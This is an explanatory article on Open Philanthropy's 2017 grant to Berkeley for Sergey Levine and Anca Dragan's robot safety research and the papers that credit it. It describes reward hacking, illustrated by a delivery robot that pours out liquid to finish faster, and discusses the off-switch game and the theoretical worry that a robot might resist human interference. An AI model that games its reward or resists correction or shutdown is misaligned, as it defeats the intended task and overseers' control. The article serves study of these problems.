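# Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to UC Berkeley for Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan's AI safety research

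## The October 2017 award and the people it named

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, recommended two gifts totalling $1,450,016 to the University of California, Berkeley. The money was for a four-year project on AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm their makers did not intend. Berkeley professors Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan were to lead the project. Each planned to spend about 20% of their time on it, with help from four graduate students.

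These terms come from Open Philanthropy's public entry for the award, *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research*. The grant investigator, the staff member who examined the case for the award, was Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on risks from advanced AI. Dewey reviewed the entry but did not write it, and Berkeley staff also read it before publication. The professors planned to start with how a badly specified objective can make a robot misbehave, whether obviously or subtly. Open Philanthropy left them free to change focus along the way, so their later papers need not match the original plan.

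### The two professors' fields

Levine worked on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function, r, scores each step the system takes. If a robot in state s₁ takes action a₁, it receives the reward r(s₁, a₁), and it gradually adjusts its behaviour to make the sum of its rewards as large as it can. Robotics papers often minimise a cost function instead, which is the negative of the reward. Levine had joined Berkeley's faculty only in the fall of 2016, according to GESDA's *Sergey Levine* (2025), a short biography from a Geneva science foundation. He had already worked with colleagues on a neural network that turned camera images directly into the movements of a robot arm.

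*An Empirical Exploration of AI Safety*, Levine and Dragan's proposal, illustrates the project's central worry with a mobile robot that is asked to deliver a container of liquid. An empty container is easier to carry, so the robot pours the liquid out before delivering it. To see why a learning robot would settle on this, suppose, using invented numbers, that the engineer gives 10 points for putting the container down in the right place and takes off one point for every second the job lasts. With a full container the robot has to move slowly and takes eight seconds, so it earns 2 points. If it spends one second pouring and three seconds driving, it earns 6. Trial and error will therefore favour pouring, even though the learning algorithm is working as designed.

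The fault is in the reward function, which leaves out the liquid. This is objective misspecification, a mismatch between the objective a system has and what its designers or users want. Pouring the liquid away is reward hacking, because the robot scores well on the stated reward while failing at the intended task. A system can have a misspecified reward for a long time without any reward hacking. If the robot never happens to tip its container, it will deliver full ones, and its owner will have no reason to suspect the reward function. The engineer could add a penalty for spills, but the robot might then keep every drop and knock over a chair on the way, because the reward function leaves out the chair too.

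Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, usually a person's demonstrations, instead of relying on a rule written by hand. If a person carries a few full containers across the room, slowly and upright, the algorithm looks for a reward function on which those trips score better than the alternatives. Pouring the liquid out should then score badly. But slow, careful trips fit a person who just dislikes speed as well as one who cares about the liquid. The algorithm can also choose only from its hypothesis space, the set of objectives it can consider. If that set covers only speed and distance, no number of demonstrations will teach the robot about liquid. The same limit applies to a physical correction, where a person pushes or moves the robot to change its motion, because the robot has to interpret the push using some objective in its set, even if none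 of them is right.

Levine had published on inverse reinforcement learning since 2010, but Dragan's work focused more on people. Her InterACT Lab at Berkeley studies how robots and other AI agents work with people. By 2017 she had worked on robots that make their intentions clear through their motion, on cars that account for their effect on human drivers, and on learning objectives from human guidance. She had also co-written several of the early technical papers on AI safety, including one on inverse reward design that bears directly on the container problem. Russell (2020) explained in *Progress Report 2020* that the robot treats the reward function a person supplies as noisy, partial evidence of the true one. That evidence is probably good for situations the robot trained in but may be poor elsewhere, so the robot takes fewer risks in unfamiliar conditions.

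Levine's and Dragan's expertise appeared complementary. Levine could build robots that keep learning from their own experience, which the proposal calls lifelong learning. Dragan knew how people try to direct such robots and was familiar with the theory on wrong objectives. The proposal combined their expertise in experiments on physical robots.

### The funder and its reasons

Open Philanthropy "recommended" the gifts because of how it was set up. In June 2017, four months before the award, it separated from the charity evaluator GiveWell and became a limited liability company. Karnofsky (2017), in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, explained that the company would employ staff but would not make grants directly, and would generally recommend them to a foundation or to a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which a donor directs gifts. The foundation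 was Good Ventures, which belongs to Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its own entry for the award, *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research*, has the same sum and almost the same text, except that there the Open Philanthropy Project "awarded" the gifts. The difference looks like loose wording. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), so newer documents about it use that name.

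Open Philanthropy stated three broad goals for the Berkeley grant. It wanted to draw leading researchers into AI safety and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people actually want), so that younger people could enter the subject through them. It also hoped for progress on the technical problems and for growth in the field as a whole.

In a talk on the general strategy, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) argued that academic machine learning already contained people with the right skills for alignment research, so philanthropic money could have a direct effect. A working field needs professors who can host students, students who want to work on the problems, and workshops where they can meet, and each of these depends on the others. Up to then Open Philanthropy had supported students mainly through their professors, which is also how the Berkeley award works. Dewey also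 named two priorities for technical research. Reliability concerns systems that meet situations unlike those in their training. Reward learning, in which a system works out what people want by interacting with them, is close to what Levine and Dragan went on to propose.

Dewey put the chance of AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution at more than 10% by 2036, and thought that getting PhD students started early was among the best preparations even if such AI came soon. He acknowledged that a funder with such distant aims gets little feedback on whether its grants help. His answer was to track the field's growth, which is at least measurable. This does little to help assess a single award, though, because AI safety could grow a great deal for reasons unrelated to four students at Berkeley.

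### How large the award was

Spread evenly over four years, the $1,450,016 grant comes to about $362,500 a year. If every dollar went to the four students, each would have received $90,626 a year. The public entry has no budget, but the real figure was probably lower because the grant may also have paid for robots and some of the professors' time.

The grant was modest by Open Philanthropy's standards. Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* that it had recommended about $40 million in grants on risks from advanced AI that year, including $30 million to OpenAI, then a young nonprofit laboratory. Another $6.5 million went to three grants for technical safety research. He listed the recipients as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, "Berkeley AI Research" and Percy Liang's laboratory at Stanford. He did not name Levine or Dragan, but the Berkeley grant is very probably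 theirs, since Berkeley AI Research is the campus laboratory that Dragan helped to found. If so, their project received under 4% of the year's AI funding, and OpenAI received roughly twenty times as much.

Liang's grant is the best comparison. Open Philanthropy recommended it in May 2017 with nearly identical goals, and Dewey was again the investigator. According to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*, the grant was $1,337,600 over four years for about three graduate students and about 20% of Liang's research time. That is $334,400 a year, or at most $111,467 per student-year. Berkeley received about 8% more money and promised a share of two professors' time and one more student than Stanford, so by these crude measures Open Philanthropy funded more people per dollar at Berkeley, though the size of the difference depends on what the robots cost.

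The Stanford entry also gives far more detail about supervision. Liang first received a $25,000 planning grant, which gave him time to discuss the larger one. Two technical advisors reviewed his proposal, and Open Philanthropy acknowledged some disagreements with him about which problems mattered most. It planned to check in with him about every six months and to decide on renewal at the end, based on the research, his next steps and how well his group had served as a pipeline for students. Dewey may well have handled the Berkeley grant the same way, but the Berkeley entry gives no check-in schedule or criteria for renewal. Outside readers can judge whether the project met its funder's expectations only by the three broad goals.

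### Was Pieter Abbeel part of it?

Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley professor known for his work on robot learning, had worked closely with both Levine and Dragan but was not named in the award. The entries of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures both give Levine and Dragan as the leaders and mention no other researchers. The proposal lists the same two as its only principal investigators. Abbeel appears there only in the bibliography, as a co-author of seven of the fifteen works cited, four with Dragan and three with Levine.

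Open Philanthropy did fund Abbeel in November 2018, when it recommended two grants to Berkeley totalling $1,145,000 over three years for him and Aviv Tamar, another machine learning researcher. They were to study how generative models, which learn to produce data resembling their training examples, could make AI systems more robust and easier to interpret. Dewey was again the grant investigator. Good Ventures lists the award as *UC Berkeley — AI safety research (2018)*, which is the 2017 title with a year added. A third award, for work led by Jacob Steinhardt, followed in December 2019 and is listed as *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*. The similar titles make the three awards easy to confuse.

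| Recommended | Researchers | Amount | Term | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | Percy Liang (Stanford) | $1,337,600 | 4 years | $334,400 |
| October 2017 | Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan (Berkeley) | $1,450,016 | 4 years | $362,504 |
| November 2018 | Pieter Abbeel and Aviv Tamar (Berkeley) | $1,145,000 | 3 years | $381,667 |
| December 2019 | Jacob Steinhardt (Berkeley) | $1,111,000 | 3 years | $370,333 |

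The yearly averages are close. Open Philanthropy seems to have had a rough going rate for professor-led safety projects in these years, and the Levine and Dragan award is in the middle of that range.

### The link to the Center for Human-Compatible AI

The other source of confusion is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, or CHAI, a Berkeley research centre led at its founding by Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. In 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the centre. It listed seven "co-Principal Investigators and collaborators" alongside Russell, from Berkeley, Cornell and the University of Michigan, including Abbeel and Dragan but not Levine. Open Philanthropy's reasoning was much the same as for the later award. It thought a centre would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps build careers in it, and would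 help make the subject a normal part of machine learning.

The 2017 gifts were a separate award for one project under two professors, and Open Philanthropy's entry for them does not mention CHAI. But CHAI's five-year grant overlapped with the project's four years, and Dragan was part of both CHAI and the project. Either award, or neither, could have funded a paper of hers from 2018 or 2019 on learning what people want, and the paper's subject alone does not show which. The same caution applies to the later grants to CHAI and Dragan's laboratory.

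There is no sign that Levine joined CHAI afterwards. CHAI's *Our People*, as it stood in September 2026, lists Abbeel and Dragan as faculty but does not list Levine, either as faculty or as an affiliate. The affiliates are a looser group that includes philosophers, economists and several other Berkeley computer scientists. Levine was also not among the five new affiliates that CHAI (2020) announced in August of that year. He could still have been an affiliate for a time and then left. He did work with people at CHAI. In September 2020 Russell counted two papers that Levine co-authored among the centre's results. Levine wrote one in 2018 with Dragan and the student Sid Reddy. The other, from 2020, was about attacks against reinforcement learning systems, and his co-authors included Russell and the student Adam Gleave.

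## The research that Levine and Dragan proposed

Engineers usually build an intelligent machine by writing down an objective and making the machine better at optimising it. Levine and Dragan saw this approach as the main source of long-term safety worries, because a system that optimises well will also exploit whatever the engineer forgot to mention. They argued that the number of ways to misread or abuse a simple hand-written reward grows exponentially as a robot's surroundings become more complex. How badly a robot misbehaves probably depends on that complexity too, so researchers may see little of the problem until they experiment in suitably complex surroundings.

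They called the exponential growth "plausible" but did not derive it. A count of the possible outcomes shows where it could come from. Suppose a room holds n objects, the reward does not depend on them, and the robot can either disturb each one or leave it alone. There are then 2ⁿ − 1 ways to finish the job with something disturbed, which is 1,023 for ten objects and over a million for twenty. But most of those outcomes would earn the robot nothing extra. It saves time by knocking over a chair in its path but not one in the far corner, so the number of mistakes that training rewards could grow much more slowly.

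The case for experiments holds as long as some failures appear in rich surroundings and not in simple ones, whether or not the growth is exponential. Exponential growth would be a difficulty for the project, because a laboratory would then cover only a tiny share of what a robot could encounter in a home.

Levine and Dragan hoped to identify the most important safety problems to work on over the next five years. They acknowledged that later AI systems might differ dramatically from theirs and that their specific findings might not carry over. But they expected the practice of running safety experiments to last, with protocols and standards that others could follow. This is a sensible hedge but hard to check, since a protocol has lasting value only if other people adopt it.

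They set out four research questions:

1. How far can current and near-future algorithms abuse or misread simple instructions when a robot keeps learning in the real world?
2. What problems arise in such robots that AI safety researchers have not yet described?
3. How well do existing remedies work, and what new ones would help people to oversee these robots?
4. How visible are the problems, and do any simple cues reveal them?

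### Reward hacking on real robots

The project would use robot arms to pick up objects, set tables and clean, and mobile robots to deliver things or map outdoor areas. Some robots would learn directly which actions earn reward, while others would learn to predict what their actions do and then plan with those predictions.

In the controlled experiments, the researchers would choose tasks where the reward was likely to be wrong. The robot that empties its container before delivering it was one example. Under the invented scoring used earlier (10 points for arriving, minus one for every second), the robot earns 6 points if it pours the liquid out first and 2 if it carries the full container. The engineer could fix this with a bonus for delivered liquid, but only if the bonus exceeds the 4-point gap. A bonus of 5 would make the robot carry the full container, but it would be too small if the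 distance doubled, so that driving took sixteen seconds full or six seconds empty.

| Reward (invented numbers) | Trip | Score if full | Score if emptied first | Better-paid choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival and speed | Short | 2 | 6 | Pour |
| Arrival and speed, plus 5 for the liquid | Short | 7 | 6 | Carry it full |
| Arrival and speed, plus 5 for the liquid | Twice as long | −1 | 3 | Pour |

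An engineer who tested only the short trip would think the problem was solved.

The other example was an arm that has to grasp a fragile object. Levine's earlier work suggests how this could go wrong, since a cracked cup could pass both of its tests for a successful grasp. Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, counted a grasp as successful if the robot's fingers stopped more than a centimetre apart. As a second check, they compared pictures of the bin before and after the robot dropped the object.

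Controlled tasks mostly expose faults that people have already thought of. Levine and Dragan therefore also planned open-ended studies, in which robots would run continuously in the real world, possibly among people. These larger studies would follow pilot studies. They offered the best chance of finding unknown problems, but it is harder in an uncontrolled setting to tell whether strange behaviour comes from the reward, the training data or a worn part.

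### The robot that preferred erasers

A robot can also develop odd habits under a reasonable reward, because it chooses much of the experience it learns from. Levine and Dragan reported that the robot in the grasping experiment found a good way to pick up rubber erasers early on, and then came to prefer them overwhelmingly.

In the experiment, between 6 and 14 robot arms made about 800,000 grasp attempts over two months, reaching into bins of household and office objects. At first they moved at random and succeeded 10–30% of the time. Levine and colleagues used the results to train a neural network that predicts, from a camera image, whether a movement will end in a successful grasp. The robots then favoured movements with high predicted success. Random movements produced about half of the data, and the latest version of the network guided the rest. As Levine wrote in *Deep Learning for Robots*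 (2016), "every decision the network makes will affect what it sees next". For example, if the robots succeeded at grasping erasers early on, they would reach for them more often, and the next batch of data would contain more erasers.

The paper on the experiment doesn't mention erasers, so the proposal is the only source for the example. The paper's tests also show no obvious harm from such a preference. When the robot put each object back after grasping it, and so could return to the easy ones, it failed in 20% of 100 attempts. When it had to empty the bin, it failed in 17.5% of the first 30 attempts, averaged over four runs, and never had more than one object left. Both tests used unfamiliar objects, so they provide little evidence about objects the robot may have preferred in training. A success rate also wouldn't reveal the preference, because it counts an eraser the same as a stapler.

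### Human oversight

Levine and Dragan also wanted to know what happens when people step in while a robot is pursuing a fixed reward. They would sometimes stop the robot and sometimes guide it through the task, and watch how its behaviour changed as it kept learning. AI safety researchers had suggested on theoretical grounds that a machine might come to resist interference. Levine and Dragan would look for signs of this in ordinary tasks.

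Novices would also take part, so that the researchers could see which signals people naturally use, such as spoken instructions, gestures or a hand on the robot's arm, and then design oversight around them. The robot would not respond to most of these signals at first. This part of the plan was perhaps the least likely to fail, since it would produce useful data even if no robot ever resisted anyone.

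### Remedies for a bad objective

Uncertainty estimation measures how far a robot should trust its own predictions. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, used it so that robots could learn about collisions without wrecking themselves. They combined several neural networks trained on different samples of experience and randomly switched off parts of them. In unfamiliar places the networks' predictions tend to disagree, and the robot uses a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the chance of a crash:

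P(crash) = L(mean prediction + λ × standard deviation)

L converts any number into a probability, and λ sets the level of caution. The penalty for a crash rises with the square of the robot's speed. To take invented numbers, a mean of −3 gives a crash probability of about 5% when the predictions agree. With a standard deviation of 2 and λ set to 1, the estimate rises to 27%, and the robot would have to slow to about 42% of its original speed to keep the expected penalty the same. In tests with a quadrotor and a radio-controlled car, this approach led to fewer dangerous collisions during training. It would not stop the delivery robot from pouring out the liquid, because the error there is in the reward. The robot can be quite sure that pouring gets it there sooner, and its predictions are correct.

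Learned rewards address that error more directly. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) trained a neural network to infer a cost function from human demonstrations. The robot practises using the current estimate of the cost function. The algorithm then adjusts the estimate to assign the demonstrations a lower cost relative to the robot's attempts, and the cycle repeats. In one task, a robot learned to place a dish gently in a rack without anyone writing a formula for "gently". The demonstrations are still ambiguous, though, so a cost function that works for this dish and this rack could fail elsewhere.

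More interpretable control would help people spot a bad objective before it causes trouble. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) had a self-driving car choose which examples of its driving to show people. Cutting in front of another car, or braking to merge behind it, shows how the car weighs speed against safety, while a lane change on an empty road reveals little. In a user study, people predicted the car's behaviour in new situations better when the method for choosing examples allowed for imprecise human reasoning. However, only one model of imprecise reasoning clearly beat the model that assumed exact reasoning, so the result depends on how the reasoning is modelled. For the delivery robot, the informative example would be the long trip.

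Levine and Dragan planned to test all of these remedies on physical robots. They also planned to involve human users in the work on learned rewards and interpretable control.

### The earlier work behind the proposal

Levine's earlier work was evidence that he could build robots of this kind. *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (Levine, Finn and colleagues, 2015) described his camera-guided robot arm, whose network had 92,000 parameters. For *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion* (2016), Finn and Levine recorded ten robot arms making 50,000 pushes on hundreds of objects, with no human labels. A model learned from these recordings to predict what the camera would see after given movements. A user marks a point on an object and a place for it to go, and the robot picks the movements most likely to get it there. This worked on new objects too. But specifying only where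 a point should go leaves out much of what a task involves, since a cup can reach the right place lying on its side.

Dragan brought theoretical work to the proposal. She had written three papers with CHAI colleagues about machines that are unsure what people want. Two of them, on the off switch and on inverse reward design, credit Open Philanthropy as well as CHAI. The proposal lists both as earlier work, so the credit almost certainly refers to other funding, most likely the 2016 grant to CHAI. Dragan and her colleagues tested the ideas in all three papers in small games or simulated grids, not on a physical robot.

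*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) described a game in which a person knows the reward function and a robot does not, but both receive the person's reward, so both gain when the person teaches and the robot learns. In one example, a person who values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49 makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1.00. But if she makes two staples, the robot will make 90 more, worth 45.9, when 50 of each would be worth 50. She therefore does better to make one of each, which shows that the best demonstration isn't always the most efficient way to do the task. Solving such games takes a lot of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues,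 2018) later reduced the computation by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the person is rational.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose a plan and let a person decide. The paper proves that a robot working for the person's benefit never does worse by waiting for her decision if she blocks only bad plans, and does strictly better if it is unsure whether its plan is good. Suppose a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10 (invented numbers again). Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and waiting is worth 6 because she will block the bad case. The advantage disappears if the robot is certain, and it can reverse if the person often makes mistakes, as a toddler alone in a self-driving car would. A robot that is too unsure is also ineffective.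 *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any pattern of robot belief and human error, on the grounds that the original assumptions about both were typically unrealistic.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies similar doubt to a written reward function. The robot assumes that the engineer's reward works well in the training environment, so it treats any other reward that would have produced the same behaviour there as equally plausible. In the paper's simulated "Lavaland", the engineer plans for dirt and grass, but the robot later encounters lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through the lava, while one that plans for the worst of the plausible rewards usually goes around it.

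The same reasoning can keep the robot from pouring out the liquid. On the short trip, any bonus above 4 makes the robot carry the full container, so the true value of the liquid could be 5 or 20. On the long trip, the robot compares its plans with what it did in training, when the liquid always arrived, and counts pouring as a loss of either 5 or 20. Carrying the full container scores −6 in both cases, while pouring scores −2 or −17, so the full container has the better worst case. If the robot instead counted delivered liquid as a gain, the worst case would be −1 for the full container and 3 for pouring, and it would pour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran into this problem, and in their tests a comparison with training behaviour worked best.

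Their method has other limits. A robot that plans for the worst will avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. Like inverse reinforcement learning, the method is also limited by its hypothesis space.

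## Papers from 2018 and 2019 that credit Open Philanthropy

Neither Open Philanthropy nor Berkeley appears to have published a list of papers from the project, so the best available evidence is in the papers' acknowledgements. Several of Dragan's papers from 2018 and 2019, including one she wrote with Levine, credit Open Philanthropy, sometimes incorrectly as "the Open Philanthropy Foundation". None specifies a grant, so the money could have come from the 2017 award, the grant to CHAI or a student's own fellowship.

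Michael Janner's doctoral dissertation, *Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control* (2023), thanks Open Philanthropy for its support. Levine was Janner's advisor and Dragan sat on the committee, but Janner's Open Philanthropy fellowship, not the 2017 grant, almost certainly paid for the work. The dissertation thanks Daniel Dewey and Catherine Olsson as early managers of that fellowship. According to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018), Janner was one of seven students chosen from more than 180 applicants to share about $1,245,000 over five years.

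Papers by both Levine and Dragan that credit Open Philanthropy probably drew on the 2017 grant, because Levine was not part of CHAI's grant. It is harder to tell which grant supported Dragan's papers without him. Most of the papers also credit other funders, but don't list how much each one paid.

### Learning a reward from a few demonstrations

*Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) is the paper most closely tied to the grant, since both Levine and Dragan co-authored it. It addresses the ambiguity of demonstrations in inverse reinforcement learning. A neural network can easily find a reward that explains five demonstrations but fails when the furniture is moved. Xu and colleagues therefore used demonstrations of other tasks to learn what rewards tend to have in common. Most household tasks, for example, involve avoiding obstacles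 and keeping a reasonable distance from people.

They assumed that a person is more likely to choose a path with a higher total reward R:

P(path) = exp(R) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The loss, L, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the demonstrated paths, so it is low when the reward function makes the demonstrations likely. The network starts with parameters θ, and an inner update adapts them to one task:

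φ = θ − α∇L_train(θ)

Here α is the step size and ∇L_train is the gradient, the direction in which the loss on that task's demonstrations rises fastest. In the simplest case, the reward has one number for each type of ground, and the gradient for each type is the number of those tiles a robot following the current reward would cross minus the number the person crossed. If the robot would cross four grass tiles and the person crossed one, an update with a step size of 0.1 lowers the reward for grass by 0.1 × (4 − 1) = 0.3.

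An outer update then improves the starting point. It tests each adapted reward on further demonstrations of the same task, which the inner update did not use, and adds up the results over several tasks:

θ ← θ − η Σ∇L_test(φ)

The gradient is with respect to θ, and η is another step size. This makes θ a good starting point for learning, even if it is a poor reward function for any particular task. In one set of simulated houses, the robot succeeded in only 20.7% of new tasks before the inner update.

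The houses provided 1,413 tasks, 1,004 of them for training. In some, the robot had to find an object or a place, and in others it had to pick up an object and carry it somewhere. Xu and colleagues gave it five demonstrations of each new task and compared their method with learning a reward from scratch.

| Tasks | Success with learned starting point | Success from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar houses: finding | 90.7% | 87.9% |
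| Familiar houses: fetching | 52.3% | 42.4% |
| Familiar houses: published total | 77.3% | 65.4% |
| New houses: finding | 91.0% | 89.9% |
| New houses: fetching | 56.3% | 48.1% |
| New houses: published total | 82.6% | 76.5% |

The published totals for the new method look too high. Judging by the from-scratch results, fetching tasks made up about 49% of the test tasks in familiar houses and 32% in new houses. With the same mix, the new method's scores average about 72% in familiar houses and 80% in new ones, so its overall advantage would be about 6 and 3 percentage points, instead of 12 and 6. The method still helped, mainly with fetching. Training one reward on all the earlier tasks and then adjusting it did worse than starting from scratch.

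Xu and colleagues also tested the method in a simpler world seen from above, where the robot had to reach an object, avoid two others and prefer dirt to grass. They rearranged the objects after the demonstrations to check that the robot had learned these preferences and had not just memorised a route. With a few demonstrations, the learned starting point gave much better results than training from scratch, but with about 20 the results were similar. The method is therefore mostly a way to save human effort when each demonstration is slow or expensive.

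Both tests were simulations, and easier than working with a physical robot would be. The algorithm needed a model of how each action changes the world, and in the houses, every object in the images was labelled by type. The method also relies on new tasks resembling earlier ones. It could help the delivery robot learn to take liquid into account after a few demonstrations, but probably only if some earlier tasks had involved something similar.

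### Corrections that the robot cannot explain

More demonstrations do not help if the right objective is outside the robot's hypothesis space. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studied this problem with physical corrections to a real robot arm. Suppose the arm is carrying a cup and a person pushes the arm away from her body. The robot cannot represent distance from a person, but the push also happens to bring the cup closer to the table, so a standard learning algorithm would conclude that she wants the cup kept low.

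The robot's cost function is a weighted sum of features such as height above the table and the angle of the cup. After a push, the standard update is:

θ_new = θ − α(Φ_corrected − Φ_original)

θ now stands for the weights, and Φ is the total of each feature along the robot's path. If the push reduces a feature, the robot raises the cost of that feature and will have less of it in future.

Bobu and colleagues used the person's effort to judge whether a correction was relevant. Someone who wants the cup lower will probably push it more or less straight down. If she pushes mostly sideways, much of her effort does nothing to lower the cup, so she probably wanted something else. The robot calculates the smallest push, u*, that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push, u:

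β̂ = k / [2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and ‖u‖² measures the effort. A high β̂ means the push was efficient and probably relevant. The robot turns this into a probability of relevance using earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew, and then scales its update. The exact scaling also depends on how well the new weights would explain the corrected path.

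For example, suppose the weight on height is 1, the step size is 0.5, and two pushes each reduce total height by 2. The smallest push with that effect has an effort of 9, and k is 2. These numbers and the fractions of the update in the table are invented.

| Push | Effort | β̂ | New weight, standard update | Fraction applied | New weight, scaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost straight down | 10 | 1 | 2 | 90% | 1.9 |
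| Mostly sideways | 29 | 0.05 | 2 | 10% | 1.1 |

The standard rule draws the same lesson from both pushes. The scaled rule learns almost nothing about height from the sideways one.

Bobu and colleagues first asked 12 people to correct the arm's distance from the table, its distance from them or the angle of the cup. The robot did not learn during this study. The researchers later calculated what β̂ would have been if the robot had known different sets of features, so the same push could count as relevant in one calculation and irrelevant in another. Relevant pushes had significantly higher β̂ values (p = 0.0017, so chance would produce a difference this large less than twice in a thousand tries). Irrelevant pushes still changed the known features noticeably, so a robot using the standard rule would have learned the wrong thing from them.

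A second study tested the scaled update while the robot was learning. Another 12 people corrected an arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In half of the tasks, the robot had no feature for the fault they were trying to fix. The researchers measured regret, defined here as the gap between the features of the robot's path and those of the desired path. The new method produced lower regret when the corrections were irrelevant (p = 0.001) and did not differ significantly when they were relevant (p = 0.9991), though a study of 12 people cannot rule out slightly higher regret in the relevant case.

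The participants also reported less unintended learning, but they did not rate the robot as better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. That is expected, because the method stops the robot from learning a wrong lesson without teaching it the right one. If someone kept pushing the delivery robot's container upright, a robot with no feature for liquid or tilt might correctly not treat the pushes as evidence about speed, but still spill the liquid on the next trip. Bobu and colleagues acknowledged that a robot should ideally identify the missing feature and add it to its model. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) took up that problem, with money from other funders.

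*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), a longer version of the work, extends the method from pushes to full demonstrations and describes cases where it fails. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to move a cup while keeping it away from their bodies. Some also happened to avoid a laptop, which the robot did have a feature for. From one such demonstration, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop.

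The opposite mistake is also possible. When people showed the robot how to keep a cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. Under the robot's cost function, the best path went down to the table at once, so a sensible demonstration looked like a poor one. Combining all 12 demonstrations let the robot find the right objective in this case. A more serious problem is that some wrong objective is more likely to fit when the hypothesis space is larger. Adding objectives therefore reduces the original problem but makes what remains harder to detect. The 2020 paper reports the same user study on corrections as the 2018 one, so it does not independently confirm that result.

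### Working out a whole path from one correction

A relevant correction can still be ambiguous, because a person usually changes only one part of the robot's path. Zhang and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections*, asked how the robot should fill in the rest. Their weight update has the same form as the standard one above:

w_new = w − α[φ(corrected path) − φ(original path)]

But the robot receives only one corrected waypoint, a position that the arm should pass through at a given time, and has to guess the rest of the path the person wanted. Zhang and Dragan had it choose the path closest to the original that passes through the new waypoint and keeps the same start and end. Which path is closest depends on the choice of norm, which sets how the distance between paths is measured.

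Suppose a path has five waypoints, all at height 0, and the person raises the middle one to 1. A Euclidean norm adds up the squares of the changes in position, so the closest path leaves every other waypoint where it was. A velocity norm adds up the squares of the changes between neighbouring waypoints, so it spreads the correction along the path.

| Norm | Heights after the correction | Squared changes in position | Squared changes between neighbours |
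|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Velocity | 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0 | 1.5 | 1 |

The choice of norm affects what the robot learns as well as how smoothly it moves. If one of the robot's features is total height, the same correction changes that feature by 1 under the Euclidean norm and by 2 under the velocity norm. A smaller step size can compensate for this, and Zhang and Dragan tuned the step size separately for each norm in their simulations. But tuning doesn't help when a spread-out correction moves the path past a different object and so changes a feature the person did not mean to change.

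In simulations, spreading corrections widely lowered costs in simple scenes but worked less well in cluttered ones, where the person needed finer control. The velocity norm generally compared well with the Euclidean norm, except in scenes with both a lot of clutter and many types of object.

Zhang and Dragan then tested both norms with 26 Berkeley students and a real robot arm. The students had to teach the arm to keep a cup close to the table, over the table and away from a laptop, and could make up to five corrections with each norm. The velocity norm performed better overall (p < 0.0001), but its advantage was clear in only one of the two test environments and marginal in the other. The students also thought the velocity norm's corrected paths were closer to what they had in mind. They found the robot's responses easier to anticipate and felt less need to keep correcting it, although they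 did not find the arm physically easier to move.

The study also compared letting students correct any waypoint with requiring them to correct the one furthest from the desired path. Free choice led to lower costs, but the students who had it rated the corrected paths as a worse match for what they intended. People's impressions may therefore not show which signals teach the robot best, which is a concern for the proposal's plan to design oversight around the signals people naturally give.

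All the students saw the desired path before they began, as did the participants in Bobu and colleagues' second study. This gave the researchers an objective standard for measuring errors, but it also removed much of the difficulty of real use, where people may not know exactly what path they want until they see a bad one.

### Other papers with the same credit

Dragan also worked with Ellis Ratner and Dylan Hadfield-Menell on making hand-written rewards less error-prone. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), they let a designer write a separate reward for each training environment instead of one that has to work in all of them. The robot combines these rewards, treating each one only as evidence about the true reward, as in inverse reward design.

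This would help with the delivery robot. Under the invented scoring used earlier, the bonus for delivered liquid has to exceed 4 on the short trip and 9 on the long one. An engineer might set the bonus at 5 for the short trip and 12 for the long one. The two numbers differ, but the behaviour they produce is consistent with any true value above 9, so the robot can infer that the liquid is worth more than 9.

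In the user studies, separate rewards were easier to write and led to lower regret. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant types of terrain. The designer had to consider every trade-off anyway when all five were present, and the trade-offs were trivial when there were only two. The method saved time with five environments, but not significantly with three, seven or nine.

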